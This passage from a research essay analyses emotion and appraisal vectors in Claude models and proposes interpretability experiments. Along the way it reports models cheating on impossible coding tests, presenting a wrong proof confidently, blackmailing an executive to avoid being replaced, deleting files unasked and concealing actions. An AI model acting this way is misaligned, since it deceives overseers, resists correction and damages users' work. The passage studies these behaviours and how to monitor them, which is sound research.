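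The experiment would be more informative if researchers also asked which activity a described character would prefer, such as a monk who avoids pleasure on principle, and steered the activities as before. If "blissful" steering made the monk less likely to choose an activity but the assistant more likely to, the model would be using the vector as information about the activity and then applying each character's values. If it made both more likely to choose the activity, the steering would be acting more like a general push towards an option. Neither result would show that the model has goals outside the role it is playing. For that, choices would need consequences, such as having to complete the chosen task even when this interferes with another objective, and the preferences would have to remain stable across roles.

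The experiments on training support a similar conclusion. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked how the model felt about the possibility that Anthropic could withdraw it from service, the "brooding" vector was much more active in the trained assistant than in the base model. A general change towards a more subdued manner would explain most of this without any judgement about being withdrawn. Across the whole set of prompts, training changed the vectors' activations in much the same way on neutral questions as on challenging ones (a correlation of 0.90), though the changes were somewhat larger on the challenging ones.

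### What self-reports can add

Language models are trained on many descriptions of people examining their feelings, so they can convincingly describe how they appraise their own situation whether or not the description reflects anything inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for treating such a description as introspection. It must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The state must influence the description through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written and can read back. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely be disposed to say the corresponding word.

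The steering experiments on feelings do not meet the last condition. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model how it felt, began its answer with "I feel", and added emotion vectors, which made the matching emotion words more likely. The vectors had the same effect when the question was about an unspecified man and the answer began "He feels", so the effect on "I feel" is no evidence of a state belonging to the system. The model's longer answers about itself were also less sensitive to steering. For example, it said that it was functioning properly when the "angry" vector was added.

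Lindsey used a better question, telling several Claude models that he might inject a thought into their activations and asking whether they noticed one. In some trials he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others he added nothing. The concept alone gives the model no reason to say that it has noticed something, so a correct "yes" requires more than representing the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when he used a suitable layer and strength. They did this before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

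In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's previous answer. The model normally described the word as an accident, but if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, it described the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to determine whether it had caused the output. This is the nearest thing in these experiments to a self-agency appraisal of the system's own actions, and the injection could make it wrong. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable, has no direct evidence that the models represent their own states as states, and does not claim that they have subjective experience.

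Nobody has yet applied this method to appraisals. Researchers could add the vector for low control while a model works on a task and ask the model whether its estimate of what it can do has just changed without anything in the task causing it. They would also need to ask it about geography, to check whether steering pushes every answer towards "yes" or makes confident answers less confident. Questions such as whether the model has a body would show whether steering changes how it describes itself in general. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answers.

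Another useful test would compare steering with vectors for states defined mainly by feeling, such as bliss or terror, and vectors for states defined more by a judgement, such as skepticism. If both kinds of vector had the same effect on a model's claims about having experiences, the effect would not be specific to feeling. But a "skeptical" vector taken from stories is still an emotion vector. To find out whether appraisals have a distinct effect, researchers would also have to steer with vectors trained on ratings of control, agency or certainty.

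A reliable self-report would mostly help with the role reading, because it would connect the assistant's words to a particular internal state. By itself, it could not establish the goal reading, since the report might accurately describe a state the model maintains only for the character it is playing.

### A proposed test with two tasks

A proposed experiment would separately vary how much control a described person has over her task and how much control the model has over its own. None of the studies discussed here has carried it out.

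In every version, a user named Maria writes that her bank has frozen her account, and the model's first attempt to rename some files fails. The versions differ in whether each can do anything about their problem. Maria's bank may or may not accept appeals, and the model may or may not have a command that unlocks the files, which gives four combinations. Because both setbacks occur in all of them, pleasantness should change less than control, though people would need to rate the texts to confirm this.

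Researchers would train one probe to predict Maria's control and test it on the model's control, then do the reverse. Let $\Delta_{\text{Maria}}$ be the rise in the first probe's estimate when Maria gains control over her problem, and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ the rise when the model gains control over its own. The degree of transfer is

$$T = \frac{\Delta_{\text{model}}}{\Delta_{\text{Maria}}}.$$

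If the two rises are 2.0 and 1.8, $T$ is 0.9, and the model represents both kinds of control along nearly the same direction. If they are 2.0 and 0.2, $T$ is 0.1, and the probe has learned something specific to Maria. The two situations must use different vocabulary, since a shared word such as "locked" could produce transfer by itself. Researchers should also take measurements during both Maria's turns and the model's, because the results for present and other speakers suggest that a direction could mean "the present speaker has control" and so refer to different people at different points.

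Another version of the test would have the model read a transcript of another assistant whose files are locked. If a probe for the model's own control responded just as strongly to this transcript, it would be detecting a described situation. If it responded only when the model itself had to rename the files, we could no longer explain the response by saying that the probe tracks the situation of a person described in the text.

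The next step would be to add or subtract the direction for the model's own control after the first failure, then count how many different methods the model tries before it gives up or asks for help. Some tasks should be solvable on a later attempt, so that persistence is worthwhile. Subtracting the direction should make the model stop sooner, and adding it should make the model continue longer. Behaviour is a better measure than emotion words because a vector that makes "frustrated" more likely may not affect what the model does about the files. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, so the control direction should also be tested after removing the emotion vectors from it.

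Steering could shorten the model's work just by damaging its abilities. Researchers could check for this by steering with a random vector of the same length and by testing the steered model on unrelated problems. They could also steer with the direction for Maria's control. If that changed the model's persistence as much as the direction for the model's own control did, the same representation would serve both, regardless of the transfer score.

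A clear effect would support the role reading and would be the first evidence of this kind for appraisals. Researchers could then test the goal reading by changing the role, for example with instructions saying that the assistant in this conversation doesn't mind whether anyone ever renames the files. If the model then stopped after one failure, however much control it had, its persistence would depend on the role it had been given. If it kept looking for a way around the lock, and the control direction still predicted how long it would keep trying, it would be more plausible that the model has a goal that doesn't come from the described role. Even then, training might have given the model a default role that one sentence of instructions cannot override.

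## Whether emotion directions stand in for the situation

If an assistant has tried every command it knows and still cannot rename a user's files, and its "desperate" vector is active, the vector may reflect a state that pushes the assistant towards drastic measures. It may also reflect only the shortage of options, since people use words like "desperate" when they write about someone in that position.

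In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that the published results fit both explanations. Her evidence comes mainly from the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the abilities and safety of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners.

### Two explanations of the same vectors

One explanation, which Peiris calls the functional-emotions hypothesis, is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive what it does. The "desperate" vector becomes active when the assistant is cornered, and its activation makes extreme measures more likely. The hypothesis doesn't require the model to have feelings, or even a full emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes the strongest current evidence as evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions.

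The situational-context hypothesis is that the model represents the structure of the problem it faces, such as how many actions remain, whether their consequences can be undone and how persistent the goal is, and then continues the text the way such situations usually continue. For example, in human writing, people with no options left often do something extreme. On this view, an emotion vector captures only the part of the situation that correlates with emotional language. Researchers extract these vectors from stories about named emotions, so they would find such a direction whether or not this hypothesis is true.

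Adding an emotion vector can change behaviour whether the vector represents a functional emotion or is a proxy for the situation, so this result alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, if the "desperate" vector overlaps with a direction for having few options left, adding it also moves the hidden state along that direction. The model would then behave differently even if only the few-options direction affected its behaviour. Similarly, steering an appraisal can push an emotion directly if their vectors overlap.

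*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors worked at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, and concludes that the vectors are more than correlational artefacts. The result shows that the vectors have an effect, but that effect could come from their overlap with something else. Emotion steering also made a Qwen model produce Chinese words, so the vectors can affect more than emotion.

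A better test would first remove from the "desperate" vector whatever it shares with a direction for having few options. If adding the remainder still led to more extreme behaviour, the shortage of options could not be the whole explanation. The "desperate" vector would look like a proxy for that shortage if the remainder had no effect but the few-options direction still had one with the "desperate" vector removed from it. The test needs a good few-options direction, which Peiris does not supply.

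She also argues, too strongly, that emotion probes cannot detect any dimension orthogonal to all 171 emotion vectors. Two orthogonal directions can still give correlated readings if the activations along them vary together, as happens with appraisal and emotion probes in late layers. The probes miss a concept outside the space of emotion vectors only if it also varies independently of everything they measure.

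### Desperation during failed tasks

The system card's main example is a single transcript in which Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified but tried to prove it anyway. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose steadily and stayed high while the model claimed to give up but kept trying. Activation dropped when the model settled on a trivial version of the problem, with the free variables set to zero, and spiked again when it briefly doubted this would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

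In a second transcript, a command-line tool returned no output. The "frustrated" vector peaked during the first failed commands, while the "desperate" vector rose gradually over 847 attempts, fluctuating as the model tried increasingly odd workarounds. The model never found a working method, so this transcript doesn't show how the vectors would respond to one. The model also wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate", so some of the activation may reflect those words rather than the failures.

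Peiris describes the signal as high when no path is available and lower once the model finds one, even an illegitimate one. The proof transcript fits this description, apart from the later spike. The card also briefly reports that desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed a test and dropped when the model hacked the test.

A transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues published from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits less well. The model had to write a function that summed lists of numbers, and one test required an impossible speed. The numbers in the test lists were all evenly spaced, so a formula could pass the tests without adding them up. Activation of the "desperate" vector stayed high while the model considered and chose this trick. It dropped only when the tests passed, partly returned while the model rechecked the solution, and then dropped again. The activation followed success more closely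 than it followed the discovery of a way to pass the tests.

The published curves for Mythos Preview cannot establish the timing because they are rolling averages, over 500 tokens for the proof and 2,000 for the broken tool, which blur the order of events close together. All three transcripts are also individual examples, so they show that a pattern can occur but not how often it does.

### Raising desperation and lowering calm

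Steering provides stronger evidence because Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often behaviour changed. They used seven programming tasks like the list summation, with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could either admit this or cheat (reward hacking). They also used a scenario in which the assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs.

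The steering strengths in the table are fractions of the average length of the hidden state.

| Vector | Change | Reward hacking, strength 0.1 | Blackmail, strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Raised | About 70% | 72% |
| Desperate | Lowered | About 5% | 0% |
| Calm | Raised | About 10% | 0% |
| Calm | Lowered | About 65% | 66% |

Raising "desperate" and lowering "calm" therefore had similar effects on how often the model cheated, but its writing differed. In the published list-summation example with "desperate" raised, the model's prose was composed and showed no visible emotion as it cheated. With "calm" lowered, it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

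Peiris takes this as evidence against functional emotions. If desperation caused the cheating, she argues, more of it should have made the model sound desperate. But this contrast comes from example transcripts of one task. In the blackmail scenario, raising the "desperate" vector did make the model's reasoning frantic, and in one run the model concluded that a threat was its only chance to survive. The vector can evidently affect both behaviour and tone, and a coding task may offer less opportunity to express emotion. People can also act out of desperation while sounding composed.

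The situational hypothesis also does not predict that only one of the interventions would produce agitated writing. If both move the model into a context where cheating is likely, some other difference between them has to explain the contrast.

Steering towards desperation changed the model's behaviour but not the tone of its output. Peiris reports this correctly at first, but reverses it later in the same note when she discusses the consequences for safety. The error matters for her warning that steering towards calm may make a model sound better without making it behave better. The reward-hacking results do not support that warning, because steering towards calm greatly reduced cheating on these tasks. The warning could still apply to other behaviour.

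### Positive emotions before destructive actions

Peiris has a better case in a different part of the system card. Anthropic took coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. It cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue. Steering with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, and steering with frustration or paranoia made them less common. Vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" also reduced them. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were on average more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think.

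Both paranoia, an emotional state, and perfectionism, a trait, made the model more careful. Peiris thinks the natural explanation is that both shift the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. The card's measurements suggest that deliberation is a shared step, since all these vectors also changed how often the model stopped to deliberate, and deliberation made destructive actions less likely. But different causes can lead to the same step, as when two people reread a contract, one because she distrusts the other party and the other because she is thorough.

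Peiris also sees a conflict between these results and the reward-hacking ones, because negative emotion protects against destructive actions but seems to promote cheating. The results conflict only if all negative emotions should have the same effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not determine the outcome. Peiris objects that if every emotion can have its own effect, the functional-emotions hypothesis becomes hard to falsify. Her alternative has the same problem, because it allows each situation to have its own emotional correlates and typical continuation. To test either hypothesis, researchers need to predict what a given vector will do.

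### Arousal and preferred tasks

Anthropic also measured preferences between 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real use. For each of four models, it compared a task's preference rating with the emotion vectors' activations just before the model began its answer. Across the four models, preference correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 and with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. For Mythos Preview, preference had its strongest positive correlations with the "awestruck" and "amazed" vectors and its strongest negative correlation with "indifferent".

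Anthropic concludes that the models represent more engagement on preferred tasks, but not necessarily more positive emotion. Peiris cites this as an example of emotion probes measuring something other than emotion. But arousal is part of emotion, so the result is mainly evidence against treating the vectors as measures of how pleasant a task is. The correlations are also modest, accounting for about 12 to 18 per cent of the variation in preferences.

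In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, preferences correlated strongly with the "blissful" vector. The two results may not conflict, because the earlier study used short descriptions of activities, while the later one used requests that often came from people in difficulty. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which task would be most helpful instead of which it preferred, the "desperate" vector correlated most with its choices (0.48). This is probably because people in desperate circumstances need help most. If so, the vector reflected the user's situation at least as much as the assistant's.

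### How an appraisal account could fit both

Several of the features that Peiris lists as parts of a situation resemble appraisal dimensions:

| Feature of the situation | Closest appraisal | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of constraints | Goal congruence and controllability | A constraint can be severe without hindering anything the person wants |
| Number of available actions | Controllability | Many actions may be available and none of them useful |
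| Reversibility of consequences | Controllability of the consequences | An irreversible outcome may be welcome |
| Persistence of the goal | Goal relevance | A goal can last a long time and still be unaffected by an event |
| Likelihood of monitoring | No close match | It affects what will happen to the person afterwards |

In appraisal terms, desperation would combine high goal relevance, low goal congruence and little control, with something left to try. On a causal appraisal account, a model could represent its dwindling options, evaluate them against its task, and form an emotion representation that affects what it does next. The emotion vector would then reflect the situation and also help drive behaviour, so both hypotheses would be partly right.

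This is an inference from the published results, because Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues, and Peiris did not measure appraisal dimensions in any of these episodes. The match in the table is also incomplete. Appraisals judge a situation in relation to someone's goals, but most of Peiris's features can be described without mentioning a goal.

The account would help explain why the preference correlations went with arousal more consistently than with valence. An event that matters a great deal can be good or bad, so a representation of goal relevance should show that pattern. The account could also explain why "sad" and "desperate" had opposite effects on blackmail. People tend to be sad about a loss they cannot undo and desperate about one they might still prevent, and only a preventable loss gives them a reason to act.

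Destructive actions are harder to explain. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think because, in people, they bring rumination and a reduced sense of agency. A reduced sense of agency is close to an appraisal of low control. But if low control makes the model hesitate before deleting files, it is not obvious why it should also make the model cheat on an impossible test. The account needs at least one more dimension, such as how urgent the task is or whether an untried option remains. Researchers would have to specify that dimension before the experiment, or the account could be called unfalsifiable.

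### Satisfaction with a wrong proof

In appraisal theory, satisfaction depends on judging that one has succeeded, and that judgement can be wrong. A student who believes she solved every exam problem feels satisfied, even if she misread the first question and will fail. Peiris calls the rise in satisfaction over the incorrect proof anomalous for functional emotions because the model had achieved nothing, but a mistaken judgement of success would explain it.

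The answer depends on the model having treated the proof as successful, which is unclear from the transcript. The model had noticed early on that the problem was underspecified, and then went over the trivial version 56 times. The "satisfied" vector may have reflected a mistaken evaluation of the proof, relief at having something to submit, or just the confident tone in which people present finished work. The last possibility is a serious one because emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 predicted the tone of upcoming text well.

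Researchers could compare wrong proofs that a model accepts as correct with wrong proofs that it recognises as flawed but is told to present confidently. On an appraisal account, the "satisfied" vector should be more active for the proofs the model accepts. If it were equally active in both cases, it would track the presentation of finished work. The original episode cannot distinguish these explanations because belief in success and confident writing occurred together.

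### Measuring all three on the same episodes

Peiris proposes applying both emotion vectors and sparse-autoencoder features to the same episodes. For the card's examples of strategic concealment, Anthropic reported sparse-autoencoder features but no emotion-vector measurements, so it is unknown whether emotion probes would have detected anything. For the failed tasks, it reported emotion vectors but no sparse-autoencoder features.

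The two methods can be combined. For example, the ten emotion vectors closest to the direction of a feature for unsafe and risky code were all negative and high-arousal. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so no single emotion vector accounts for more than about 2 per cent of the squared length of the feature's direction. All 171 together might account for much more, but the card gives no combined figure. Strongly amplifying the feature often made the model refuse to continue, so Anthropic suggested that the feature represents both the action and a negative evaluation of it.

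There seems to be no preprint replying to Peiris, though there may be replies elsewhere. Anthropic has since published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, emotion probes in Mythos 5 showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when an interview question began by introducing the company's model welfare team. This again shows that context affects the vectors, which both hypotheses allow, but not how the vectors and other features behave together when a model is failing at a task.

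Adding appraisal vectors to Peiris's comparison would make it more informative. If features for cheating were strongly active while emotion and appraisal vectors barely changed, monitoring either kind of vector would miss the behaviour. If the vector for low control rose while the emotion vectors barely changed, appraisals would be the better warning sign. Peiris also expects emotion probes to miss some kinds of escalation, and suggests testing them on simulated nuclear crises. In one study she cites, three models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of such simulations.

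If the activations all rose around the same time, their order would matter, but less than Peiris suggests. She holds that desperation is a correlate and not a cause if features associated with reward hacking become active before the "desperate" vector or at the same time. On the causal appraisal account, however, a representation of the situation should come first, and the emotion could still affect behaviour, just as people may leave a building because of an alarm even though the smoke appeared before it sounded.

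Researchers could use the kind of correction proposed for the rewritten accounts to measure how much of the effect passes through the emotion vector. They would remove the legitimate solution, hold the hidden state's position along the "desperate" vector at its value from before the removal, and check how much of the rise in cheating disappears. Doing the same with the vectors for control and goal relevance would show whether they account for more of the rise.

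Researchers could separate appraisals from a plain description of the situation by keeping the available options the same and changing only how much the task matters. For example, a hospital could need the program that evening in one version, while in the other the program is a practice exercise that nobody will use. A representation of how many options remain should be equally active in both. Goal relevance should be lower for the exercise, and if the "desperate" vector reflects an evaluation of the situation, it should be less active too.
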